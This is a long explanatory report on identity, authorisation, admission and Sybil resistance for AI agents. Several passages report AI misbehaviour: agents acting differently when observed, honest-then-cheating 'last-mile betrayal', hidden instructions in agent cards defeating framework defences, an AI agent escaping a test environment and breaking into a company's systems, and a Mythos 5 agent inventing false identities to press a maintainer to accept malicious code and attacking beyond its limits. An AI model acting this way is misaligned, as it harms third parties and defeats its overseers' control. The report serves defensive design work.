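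A cart that the manager signed is strong evidence of consent to that purchase. When the agent produced the cart, the strength of the evidence depends on how well the conditions in the intent mandate describe what the manager wanted. If the manager wanted office chairs but wrote "chairs", a set of bar stools might qualify. Two carts of $300 could also each satisfy the same $500 mandate, so whoever processes the payments still has to check their total.

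Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce replace the card number with a payment token, which the card network links to a particular agent and to permissions the cardholder has approved. A stolen token is much less useful than a stolen card number. Because payments to different sellers pass through the network, it is better placed than any one shop to enforce the $500 total. It cannot count money that the agent spends through another card or a bank transfer. Visa has also added a way for agents to sign their web requests, so that a shop can recognise an approved agent before checkout.

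These schemes mostly assume that the buyer already has an account or a card on file. KYAPay, another protocol that South covers, is for an agent's first visit to a new service. It combines verified identity details and payment information in one token, so the agent can register and pay in a single step.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million a month. MCP's current rules for authorisation are in its *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July release. Authorisation is optional, but services that offer it over the web are expected to follow a version of the OAuth flow.

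An agent's first request has no token, so the MCP server, the program that provides the tools, refuses it and points to an authorisation server, ideally with a list of the permissions needed. The agent's software then identifies itself, preferably through a web address where it publishes its details. Open registration, which produced many anonymous clients, is now deprecated and remains only for authorisation servers that do not support the newer method. Once the software has identified itself, the user approves the request in a browser, and PKCE protects the authorisation code.

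The agent must name the MCP server it wants to use, and that server must reject any token issued for a different one. The server also must not pass the agent's token on to anyone else. Without these rules, a malicious chair-search tool could try an agent's token on the manager's email service. The tokens are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at the intended server until it expires.

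If the agent later needs more authority, the server refuses its request and lists the missing permissions. The agent then asks for those plus everything it has requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. This is consistent with the narrowing rule because the user, not the agent, grants the new authority. But over a long task the agent can accumulate much more authority than any one step requires.

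The specification covers the connection between the agent and the MCP server. That server often has to call another company's service to do the work, which requires separate authorisation. In October 2025, South found that this second connection often relied on custom code.

### Chains that cross organisations

Kasselman and colleagues describe a standard method for an agent authorised in one organisation to get access to another's services. The agent gives its token to the first organisation's authorisation server and receives a signed grant addressed to the second organisation's server. The agent presents the grant to the second server, which checks it and issues a token for the second organisation's services. This works when the second server already trusts the first.

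Now suppose the manager's agent hires a sourcing agent from another company, which asks a dealer's agent to reserve the chairs. The dealer may trust the sourcing company but know nothing about the manager's employer, so it has to decide whether to believe the sourcing company about what the manager approved. South proposes that the last service cryptographically verify the whole chain back to the manager, which requires all three organisations to record delegation in compatible ways. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens don't support this adequately because their designers assumed a single trust domain and a few handovers.

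Cancelling the grant is harder still. If the manager changes their mind on Wednesday, the home server can stop issuing tokens, but a sub-agent two companies away may already have one that works until Friday. Organisations can send each other cancellation notices through a standard called the Shared Signals Framework, but this only helps if every organisation in the chain uses it.

### When the person isn't there, or is asked too often

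An agent may work for days after the person who authorised it has closed the browser. A refresh token lets it obtain new access tokens without another login, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July MCP release clarified how agents can request one. But a refresh token only prolongs authority that the person has already given. The agent still has to ask before exceeding that authority, for example if the best chairs cost $540 and the person approved less.

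Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an agent get a manager's approval for a purchase while the manager is elsewhere. The agent sends a request to the authorisation server, which sends a message to the manager's phone. The message can describe the purchase, and the agent can do other work while it waits for the answer. Kasselman and colleagues require a step like this even if the manager has already clicked "approve" in the agent's own window. That click reaches only the agent's software and gives the seller nothing to verify, so the authorisation server has to turn it into a grant. They acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task.

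Another gap is in authorising agents that work for a team. An agent in a shared chat channel may take instructions from five people with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that handles this.

Asking people for approval more often is not necessarily safer. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. A person asked to approve each change couldn't consider them all and would soon approve them by reflex, which is known as *consent fatigue*. NIST compares this to attacks in which a criminal sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. The comparison is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence of how often people would approve a harmful request from their own agent.

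South suggests several ways to ask the user for approval less often. The user could set a policy in advance, such as a budget, and software would enforce it. The user could approve a goal in plain language, which an AI system would translate into specific permissions. Or the system could allow routine actions and ask only about unusual ones. All of these require somebody to grant authority before knowing exactly what the agent will need, and the AI system could translate the goal into the wrong permissions. A firm spending limit is useful because it holds even if that happens.

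Companies are already moving the decision away from individual users. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) says MCP's maintainers heard that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest problems for business users. An extension that became stable in June lets an employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use. Anthropic's version for Claude, *Enterprise Managed Auth*, replaces the consent screen with a signed statement about the employee's identity from the employer's login system. This removes many prompts, but the resulting token is evidence that the employer permits the connection, not that the employee agreed to any particular use of it.

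### Competing drafts and a proposal for audit trails

Standards writers disagree on how much of OAuth to keep. At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth group in June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation alone. Fletcher argued that agents need something more capable than the subject and actor fields, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Dick Hardt went further, saying OAuth lacks the right foundation. His alternative, AAuth, had three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term repairs to existing systems from replacements that might take nearly a decade.

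Flanagan notes that Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a different proposal, also named AAuth, that extends OAuth instead of replacing it. Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The OAuth group kept discussing agents through the autumn, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussion there does not make a draft a standard. The case for replacing OAuth looks weakest for a single delegation inside one company, which South thinks OAuth already handles well, and stronger for long chains of delegation between companies.

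AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) addresses the narrower problem of working out afterwards who authorised what. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user cannot tell which agent went wrong.

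In their design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep separate records and label them with a shared tracking number. An earlier version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), defines four kinds of record:

- *Interaction records* contain the user's instructions and approvals.
- *Action records* describe what an agent did at a tool or service.
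- *Delegation records* list who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- *Authorisation transition records* track changes in permission, such as an approval or a cancellation.

For consequential actions, an independent log also stores a signed copy or a hash of the record, so that nobody can later deny the record existed. In the chair example, an auditor could find both $300 delegation records under the $500 instruction and add them up, but the agent would already have spent the money because the design does not cover live enforcement. It also cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. The shared tracking number creates the same privacy problem as a permanent agent name.

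The proposal is still at an early stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session aimed at forming a working group, and the IETF declined on 6 July. AUDIT did get a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127 in November, a type of meeting the IETF uses to test interest in a topic. The agenda included half an hour of open discussion on what a group should cover. Such a meeting cannot create a working group by itself, and the architecture Kühlewind outlined there was still an individual draft.

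## Who decides which agents get in, and how are they removed?

A marketplace can verify the manufacturer's purchasing agent, its operator and its $20,000 grant and still not want it as a trader. The marketplace also has to keep reviewing its decision, because the operator may change the agent and a well-behaved agent may start to misbehave. A careful host would go through eight steps:

1. The manufacturer applies. It names the agent's operator and principal, a person to contact and the kinds of trade the agent will make.
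2. The marketplace checks the agent's credentials and looks for the operator on its list of past removals.
3. Someone with authority to bind the manufacturer accepts the terms. Reid and colleagues suggest that these set standards of conduct, name arbitrators and give a cancellation period for high-value deals.
4. The agent trades in a test copy of the market, where no money changes hands.
5. The marketplace admits the agent with low limits, say $1,000 an order and $5,000 a week, counted across all the manufacturer's copies.
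6. It raises the limits if the agent trades without trouble.
7. If something looks wrong, it suspends the agent, which can make no new trades while staff investigate.
8. If they confirm misconduct, the marketplace removes the agent, settles its open orders and, where the rules allow, tells other hosts why.

The trial run should catch agents that misread the marketplace's messages or ignore its rules. It is weaker evidence about agents that behave differently when observed. Reid and colleagues describe a check for this, in which testers change only the part of the agent's instructions about monitoring and see whether its behaviour changes. They also propose that members test their agents together, because some failures, such as collusion on prices, appear only when agents with competing owners interact. An operator can still swap the model a day after the trial, so the terms should require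 operators to report such changes and repeat the trial.

A clean record can also mislead. An agent can deal honestly while the stakes are low and cheat once they are high, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. If the marketplace raises the weekly limit from $5,000 to $200,000 after three good months, a fraudster can make small honest trades for three months and then commit one large theft. Raising limits in smaller steps or requiring a deposit makes this less profitable.

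Suspension has to be fast, so software will often trigger it. For automatic limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. But a member cannot contest a suspension without knowing the reason. The marketplace could publish the rule, keep the exact threshold private and show the suspended member the evidence afterwards. It also needs a quick appeals process, since a rival might deliberately trigger a member's suspension.

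### A platform, a federation or an open registry

In this example the marketplace runs every step itself. Other systems divide the work differently.

| | Platform that admits members | Federation that accepts its members' credentials | Open registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The platform | The member that vouches for the agent; the others accept its word | Nobody controls registration; each host chooses whom to deal with |
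| Who is liable? | The operator, under its contract with the platform | The operator and, if the agreement says so, the member that vouched for it | Whoever the injured party can trace, which may be nobody |
| Who can remove an agent? | The platform | The vouching member everywhere; any other member from its own system | Each host from its own system; often nobody from the registry |
| Who cannot get in? | Operators that the platform rejects or that cannot meet its terms | Operators that no member will vouch for | Almost nobody at registration, but hosts may ignore an entry with no other evidence behind it |

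A platform has a contract with every operator and can act against any of them immediately. But it also has commercial interests. A marketplace that sells its own purchasing agent, for example, has a reason to find fault with competitors' agents.

A payment card network is a federation, in which a shop accepts cards from banks it has no contract with because they belong to the same network. In a federation for agents, the manufacturer would pass one member's vetting and could then trade with all of them. This saves repeated applications, but the least careful member sets the admission standard for everyone. Members can guard against this by auditing each other and making each member pay for losses its agents cause.

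An open registry lists any agent whose operator follows the required format. ERC-8004, a registry standard for the Ethereum blockchain, takes this approach. Reid and colleagues report that agents in the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents have shared an environment for more than a year, registered themselves in public directories so that outside agents could find them. Registration requires little of such an agent, and a host learns little about the agent from its listing.

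### How agents find each other

An agent first has to find the other party. In April 2025 Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent advertises its abilities in an *Agent Card*, a file in the JSON data format. The card gives the agent's name, version and provider, the address that accepts requests, descriptions of its skills, and the login methods it supports. The operator usually publishes the card at a standard address on its own web domain.

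The operator can also sign the card, though A2A does not require this. The signature covers a standardised form of the file, so a harmless change in spacing does not invalidate it. The signature helps only a client that already has reason to trust the key that made it.

Even a signed card is only the operator's own description of its agent. If a dealer promises two-day server delivery on its card, the signature shows only that the dealer made the promise. The client's model also has to read the card's descriptions, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Signing does not prevent this if the attacker published the card. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions hidden in the documentation of agents' skills got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

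A client that does not know the dealer's domain needs a directory. MIT's Project NANDA is building a federated index that many institutions run together. According to Reid and colleagues, the index will also attach reputation signals to agents, such as their accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. These signals come from agents' reports about each other, so a group of agents could inflate each other's scores, and no institution is responsible for the scores.

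At a session in Vienna on 21 July 2026, the IETF discussed a proposed working group on discovery called DAWN, then short for Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities. Its supporters started from a complaint in an IETF draft that agents today find each other through proprietary directories or manual configuration, which keeps them in separate ecosystems.

Much of the session recorded in the IETF (2026) minutes was about how far a search for agents should reach. Eric Rescorla asked whether the group meant to answer questions such as who on the internet can translate French into English. Rescorla thought discovery on that scale was implausible and a completely different problem from finding an agent inside an organisation. Jonathan Rosenberg called global discovery unsolvable and added that existing directory standards could already handle much of the work inside one company. If both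 are right, the useful new work is on discovery that reaches beyond one company but not across the whole internet. Jari Arkko proposed one such case, in which a client learns about an agent from a party it already knows and trusts.

Other participants objected that the proposal left out trust. Usama Sardar said this made little sense at internet scale, where some of the agents a client discovers might be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before discovery. Participants also disagreed about building on DNS, which computers use to look up domain names. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a query such as finding an MRI, and Rescorla called the whole question "comically premature".

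The IETF then narrowed the proposal and approved it. In IETF comments from August, Charles Eckel welcomed a draft charter that put stable identifiers for agents, and most trust management, out of scope. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is dated 22 October, and the working group is now active under that new name. It will work out how a client can discover an AI resource's public properties, including how to reach it and what it offers. The narrower charter partly addresses the complaints about scope. The complaints about trust remain unresolved, and a client that finds a dealer this way will still need some other reason to believe the dealer's card.

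### Removing an agent

The marketplace can remove the purchasing agent from its own system without anyone's help. It can add the agent to a blocklist that it checks at every request, so the agent's next request will fail. But the agent's credential still works everywhere else until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

An issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials for hosts to download. A host that downloads the list once an hour may keep accepting a revoked agent for up to an hour. The host can instead check each credential with the issuer as it arrives. This removes the delay, but it lets the issuer see where every agent is trading. If a million agents each made 10 requests a second, the issuer would also have to answer 10 million queries a second.

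Short-lived credentials avoid the queries, because the issuer can just decline to renew. Suppose an agent makes *r* requests a second and its credential lasts *T* seconds. An attacker who takes over the agent just after a renewal can make at most *r* × *T* requests before the credential expires. If there are *N* agents, the issuer has to process *N* / *T* renewals a second on average. For 10 requests a second and a million agents, this gives:

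| Credential life | Most requests before expiry | Renewals a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 864,000 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 278 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 3,333 |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from 24 hours to 5 minutes divides the attacker's requests by 288 and multiplies the issuer's work by the same number. A large service can compute 3,333 signatures a second without difficulty, but keeping it reachable at every moment is harder. If agents renew only at expiry, a five-minute outage would cut off every agent on a five-minute credential but only about 0.35% of those on a 24-hour one.

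These figures also assume that the issuer knows when to stop renewing. If nobody notices the takeover for six hours, the compromised agent keeps renewing its five-minute credential and makes 216,000 requests. It can make at most 3,000 more after the issuer acts, so the marketplace would gain much more from noticing the takeover sooner than from shortening the credential further. Short-lived credentials work better against a thief who has copied the agent's key to another machine, provided that the issuer checks the machine at each renewal. The stolen credential then stops working within five minutes, even if nobody has noticed the theft. NIST observes that many organisations already run short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the credentials should be equally short-lived.

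Some standards include revocation only at higher levels of conformance. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a framework for agent identity and delegation that Vouched, an identity-checking company, donated to an industry body in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) lists three levels. Level 1 works with the login tokens that organisations already use. Level 2 adds decentralised identifiers, credentials for delegation and support for revocation. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of the agent throughout its life. A marketplace that needs to cut off a rogue agent quickly should ask which level a trading partner has reached, not just whether it supports KYA-OS.

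Removing an agent also requires removing its copies and sub-agents. Reid and colleagues warn that copies an organisation believes it has shut down may keep running, and that others would still attribute the copies' actions to that organisation. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, as a way to create, update and revoke agents' identities. SCIM could transmit the instruction to delete an account, but it could not find unregistered copies.

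### Who should issue the credentials?

On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment broke into a sales tool at WorkOS, a maker of login software, and copied a large number of records. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* recounts that WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read the company's first notice and wrote in. A credential naming the researcher would have identified the owner sooner, but an agent that breaks in doesn't need to present one. Identity rules help most where the host rejects every request without a credential.

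Several kinds of organisation could issue these credentials. One model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives free certificates to any website whose owner passes an automatic test of control over the domain. A similar service for agents would treat a hobbyist and a bank alike, but a host would learn very little about either, because control of a domain does not show who the operator is or whether it can pay for a loss.

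Companies that sell and run domain names have their own proposals. GoDaddy's Agent Name Service gives each agent a name that includes its version and its operator's domain. The Linux Foundation formally took over the project on 10 November, with eleven named backers, though CircleID notes that a security review in June found that the demonstration software used only mock cryptography. DNSid, from the registry company Identity Digital, is narrower and has the owner publish one signed record under the agent's domain. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, it is meant to keep the responsible party traceable even after the domain changes hands. A third proposal, Groundmark, has no central registration body. An identity service confirms the operator's details and must disclose how it checked them, which is more useful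 to a host than a bare statement that it did. All these schemes build on domain names, so companies that earn money from domains would profit if every agent needed one.

AI companies know which customer pays for an agent, and they can revoke its credential and cut off its access to the model. But Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control. The operator may even compete with those agents.

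Companies that filter traffic for websites, such as Cloudflare, could enforce a credential rule across a large part of the web at once. A small shop would be protected without doing any work. But one company's refusal could also shut an agent out of thousands of sites whose owners had never considered the agent, and appealing to those owners one by one would do little to help its operator.

Governments are best placed to confirm that a person or company legally exists. In August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents but said federal agencies did not yet share a system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). A national scheme would also need recognition abroad before a foreign marketplace could rely on it.

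So far the US government's main contribution is guidance. In a February concept paper, NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August NIST promised principles for durable agent design, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project starts inside enterprises, which makes sense because an employer can issue the credentials itself, but this postpones the harder choice of who should issue credentials when the parties are strangers.

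These organisations can vouch for different facts, so a single issuer seems unnecessary. An automatic service can confirm control of a domain, a company register can confirm that the manufacturer exists, and an AI company can confirm which customer's account the agent uses. The marketplace might require the domain check before it lets an agent read listings, and all three before it accepts a $20,000 order. The verifiable credentials in KYA-OS suit this approach because different issuers can sign different statements about the same agent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation says organisations can check these credentials without coordinating in advance. They still have to agree on which issuers to believe.

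### Agents that nobody vouches for

An open-source agent run on a home computer may have no AI company, employer or web domain behind it. Reid and colleagues find that self-hosted agents have no issuer comparable to the commercial platforms, and that a significant share of agents have no verifiable identity. At the DAWN session, Steven Mih, speaking as an implementer, said that many agents have no domain name and asked the group to provide for them so that the people who run them do not become "second class citizens".

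Small operators also complain that admission costs them more per agent. A large company can spread the cost of audits, legal review and key management over thousands of agents, but a two-person firm has to pay much the same for one. Hosts that copy the requirements banks set for their suppliers may exclude the firm without ever judging its agent unsafe. Large operators also have more say in writing the rules, because they can afford to send people to the meetings.

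Hosts can fairly reply that someone has to pay when a purchase goes wrong. A self-hosted agent can create its own decentralised identifier for little or nothing, but a cheated seller can't use that identifier to find anyone to pursue. A marketplace that admitted such agents on equal terms would shift the risk to its other members.

That is a good reason to ask for accountability before a large order, but not before every request. An unknown agent could read public listings and make small prepaid purchases, since neither exposes the seller to much loss. For larger purchases, its owner could leave a deposit or find a member willing to vouch for the agent. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to their users' identities, which would give individuals a way to get their agents admitted without relying on an employer or a domain. That work is at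 an early stage.

Strict exclusion may also fail to keep agents out, because a person whose agent cannot get in under its own name can still share a password with it. The marketplace would then have the same agent in its system, but without the low starting limits or any way to suspend the agent without also suspending its owner.

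## How can a system tell that many agents belong to one party?

The marketplace's low starting limits work only if it can tell which agents share an owner. Suppose it allows each new operator $5,000 of orders a week. A fraudster who enrols twenty agents, each under a different company name, can order $100,000 of goods a week while every agent stays within its limit. Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack, and it also lets a dealer review its own goods, collect a welcome credit many times or outvote the other members.

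Authentication does not stop one person from passing off twenty agents as independent parties. Each agent can have its own valid key, and the agents' signatures do not show whether one person holds all twenty keys. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the person has not forged anything.

### Why strangers cannot prove that they are different

The standard result comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which studied networks of computers that have no common owner and store each other's files or check each other's work. A computer in such a network protects itself by sending the same job to several others. A buyer could likewise ask five agents to check a dealer's claims and accept the majority view, but that gives no protection if the dealer runs three of them.

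Without a trusted authority, a host can test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted. A direct test can show that two newcomers are separate parties only if it requires something that one party could not do alone. The host might send each newcomer a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and allow one minute for the answer. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power can solve a hundred puzzles in that minute and pass as a hundred parties. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can hold ρ identities.

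The host also has to test everyone at the same moment. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one ordinary computer can solve puzzles for one name after another and have 10,080 names by the end of a week.

Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones fails in similar ways. Suppose the host accepts anyone for whom three members vouch. An attacker who gets three names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can succeed if the honest members do not coordinate their tests. With 300 honest members, the attacker can pass the tests of three under one name, then the next three under another, and finish with 100 names, each with three honest members vouching for it.

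Douceur concludes that a large system without an authority can keep out false names only under three conditions. The participants must have nearly equal resources, they must all test every name at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for a name must exceed the number of dishonest ones. The proofs hold even in an idealised network that delivers every message. The claim that nobody can meet these conditions in practice is a judgement, but it seems safer for agents than it did for the computers of 2002, because anyone can now rent a thousand machines for an hour.

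To tell that many agents belong to one party, a system needs an authority that ties names to parties, and systems often depend on one implicitly. One storage network that Douceur discusses identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the bodies that allocate those addresses. A proposed internet privacy feature, unrelated to file storage, would have undermined that protection. Hosts that use phone numbers to tell parties apart face the same risk now that people can easily get virtual numbers.

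### What an extra name is worth

If each identity earns its owner a benefit *b* and costs *c* to create, then *k* identities yield a profit of

*k* × (*b* − *c*)

Whenever a false identity brings in more than it costs to create, the attacker does best by creating as many as possible. If a marketplace gives each new operator a $20 credit and a false operator costs $2 to set up, an attacker who creates 1,000 of them makes $18,000.

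An entry fee *f* changes the profit to *k* × (*b* − *c* − *f*), so any fee above $18 makes the attack a loss. But the marketplace has to charge honest operators too. If 10,000 of them join, they pay more than $180,000 in total, and anyone who expected to gain less than the fee stays away. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, object that fees burden people with low incomes most and do not stop the most profitable abuse. In this example the marketplace would do better to reduce *b*, for example by turning the credit into a discount on trading fees, which is worth nothing to an operator that never trades.

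The formula applies only when every name earns the same amount, which is often not the case. In a vote, false names earn nothing until one completes a majority, and that one earns the full value of winning. If control of the marketplace's dispute panel is worth $50,000 to a dishonest dealer and 100 honest members vote against, the dealer needs 101 names and could spend up to $495 on each without losing money. An $18 fee would therefore not protect the vote, although it would protect the welcome credit.

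Attackers also have set-up costs. A fraudster who spends $5,000 on software that opens accounts must create 278 false operators, at $18 profit each, to recover the money. General-purpose agents reduce this cost because they can open accounts without special software.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several false identities, without anyone asking it to, and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. This was the most serious case in UK AISI's August *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

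The conditions were unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions of all kinds in nine of the model's 43 runs. The campaign against the maintainer was one sustained episode, so it is good evidence that an agent can invent supporters but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often one would.

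UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the episode partly as a failure of the model to respect its limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that, in simulated replays, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in other companies' models.

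A host that vetted only the operator would have admitted this agent, because the operator was a reputable public body that did not know what its agent was doing. Counting accounts would also have misled the host, because one agent used several accounts, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The maintainer, however, did not need to know who owned the accounts, because malicious code is a reason for refusal no matter how many people recommend it.

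### A limit for each verified person or firm

The marketplace can act as the missing authority, or hire one, to check each operator's legal identity. It then applies its limits to each person or firm, so the fraudster needs twenty people or companies.

This works if legal identities are hard to get in quantity. Many remote checks require a photo of the applicant holding a driving licence. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic photo of this kind and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Companies are even easier to get in quantity, because one person can legally own many. If registering a company costs $100, a fraudster can register twenty for $2,000 and place $100,000 of orders a week.

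The marketplace can ask who ultimately owns each company, but a fraudster can put a friend's name on the form. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues point out in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) that people already spread their wealth across apparently unrelated shell companies to avoid tax. Tax authorities have far stronger powers to investigate ownership than a marketplace does.

### Personhood credentials

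Adler and colleagues propose a way to count people without collecting their names. An issuer, such as a government that already gives people tax numbers, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to any website that they have a valid credential without showing which one.

The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline, so enrolment relies on something physical, such as an in-person visit or a passport. It also assumes that AI cannot break the best cryptography. Whether this holds depends on the particular algorithms, and issuers would have to replace any that proved weak.

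The website also has to recognise people who come back for a second account. A common design does this with a separate pseudonym for each service:

1. The applicant's device picks a long secret number *s*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
2. To join the marketplace, the device computes a pseudonym, *p* = H(*s*, "marketplace"), where H is a hash function.
3. The device sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the marketplace that *p* comes from a certified secret but reveals nothing else about it.
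4. The marketplace looks for *p* in its records. If *p* is new, it opens an account. If *p* already has an account or a ban, it refuses.

The same credential always produces the same pseudonym at the marketplace, so a second application fails. At a recruitment site, the device hashes a different name and gets a different pseudonym. Nobody without *s* can link the two pseudonyms, even if the issuer and both sites pool their records. A site could also allow three accounts per credential by having the device include a number from 1 to 3 in what it hashes. The three pseudonyms would look unrelated even to that site.

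Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power over people's access to services. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, so a person could hold one from each. If the marketplace accepts five issuers, an attacker using only their own credentials can have at most five names. In the welcome-credit example, that limit cuts the attacker's profit from $18,000 to $90.

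The scheme works less well in a business marketplace because its credentials certify people, while firms run many of the agents there. A company with 500 employees could ask each of them to enrol and then use 500 identities.

### Linking every agent to a principal

A limit of one agent per person or firm would also exclude much honest use. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities at companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Most of these may be ordinary software accounts, but companies clearly have legitimate reasons to run many programs at once, as the manufacturer does when it uses forty purchasing agents without posing as forty manufacturers.

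The marketplace can instead require each agent's credential to identify its principal, and apply limits to the principal. The manufacturer's forty agents then share one weekly allowance, one welcome credit and one vote. Declaring a forty-first agent would not increase any of these, so the marketplace has no reason to object to it.

Sometimes the marketplace needs to know the operator as well as the principal. A software supplier may run agents for 500 manufacturers. If the marketplace counts only operators, all 500 firms have to share one allowance. If it counts only principals, it treats their agents as independent, although the supplier could steer them all and one faulty update could make them all order the wrong part at once. The principal is the right party to count for allowances, but the operator matters more when the marketplace wants several independent opinions.

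A system can also show that several agents share an owner without revealing who the owner is. Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could do this by using a personhood credential to vouch for the agents. In one of their examples, a buyer makes several low offers under different personas to convince a seller that an item is worth little. If the agents were linked, the seller would see that all the offers came from one buyer.

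The paper predicts that honest owners will link their agents voluntarily, and that people will then come to distrust any agent without a link. That distrust is fair only if honest owners can easily get a credential, but the paper reports that about 850 million people have no official identity document. The link is also only as reliable as the issuer's check that two principals are really different, so the problem of shell companies remains.

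### Computing power and hardware

A host with no issuer to rely on can require each name to use up something scarce, such as the computing power needed to solve a puzzle. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, such as a small firm's laptop, so a data centre can solve puzzles for many names using little of its capacity. Bitcoin also uses puzzles, but it gives influence in proportion to computing power, so nobody gains by dividing a machine's power among many names. A marketplace that gives each firm one vote cannot use that solution.

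The host could instead accept one agent per physical device, identified by a key that the chip maker has built in. Otsuka and colleagues argue that ensuring only one copy of an agent is running requires tying it to hardware in some such way. The chip maker then serves as the authority, but it vouches for devices, and the marketplace needs to count owners. Forty honest agents on one server would be counted as one participant. A fraudster could pass as forty participants by buying forty second-hand phones, which would cost $2,000 at $50 each, and could reuse them at the next marketplace.

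Adler and colleagues argue that requiring hardware security keys, phone numbers or email addresses prevents some duplicate accounts, but that none of these is scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

### Looking for agents that act together

The marketplace can also search its records for accounts that seem to have the same owner. Such accounts may share a bank account or a delivery address, enrol within minutes of each other or always praise the same dealer. This search needs no cooperation from the owners, and it can catch fraudsters who have passed the other checks.

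Grouping accounts by behavior works best when accounts with the same owner behave alike and accounts with different owners do not. Agents make both less likely. A fraudster can instruct each agent to write in its own style and be active at different times from the others. Hundreds of unrelated firms may use the same agent product with the same standard instructions, and their agents may respond to a price cut within the same second and in nearly the same words.

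Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, because it must compare so many pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make almost 50 million pairs. If one fraudster owns 100 of the accounts, 4,950 of those pairs are guilty. A detector that finds all of these but also flags one innocent pair in a thousand will flag about 50,000 innocent pairs, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Investigators could do better by looking for groups in which nearly every pair raises an alarm, since random errors would be scattered. But the customers of one agent product could also form such a group.

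The marketplace would also struggle to measure how well its detector works. Yaish and colleagues note that researchers who look for false names on blockchains have no record of the true owners to check their answers against. Some cryptographic tools let people create accounts with a formal guarantee that nobody can link them.

A marketplace might use a measure of inequality to check whether a few traders dominate. Suppose two traders hold $10 million each, and one splits its money into accounts of $9 million and $1 million. Standard measures of inequality across accounts then rise, although each trader still holds $10 million. Other splits make them fall. Yaish and colleagues prove, as their main result, that a measure unaffected by such splitting can depend only on the total. A marketplace that cannot tell which accounts share an owner can therefore measure how much money traders hold altogether,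 but not how concentrated it is.

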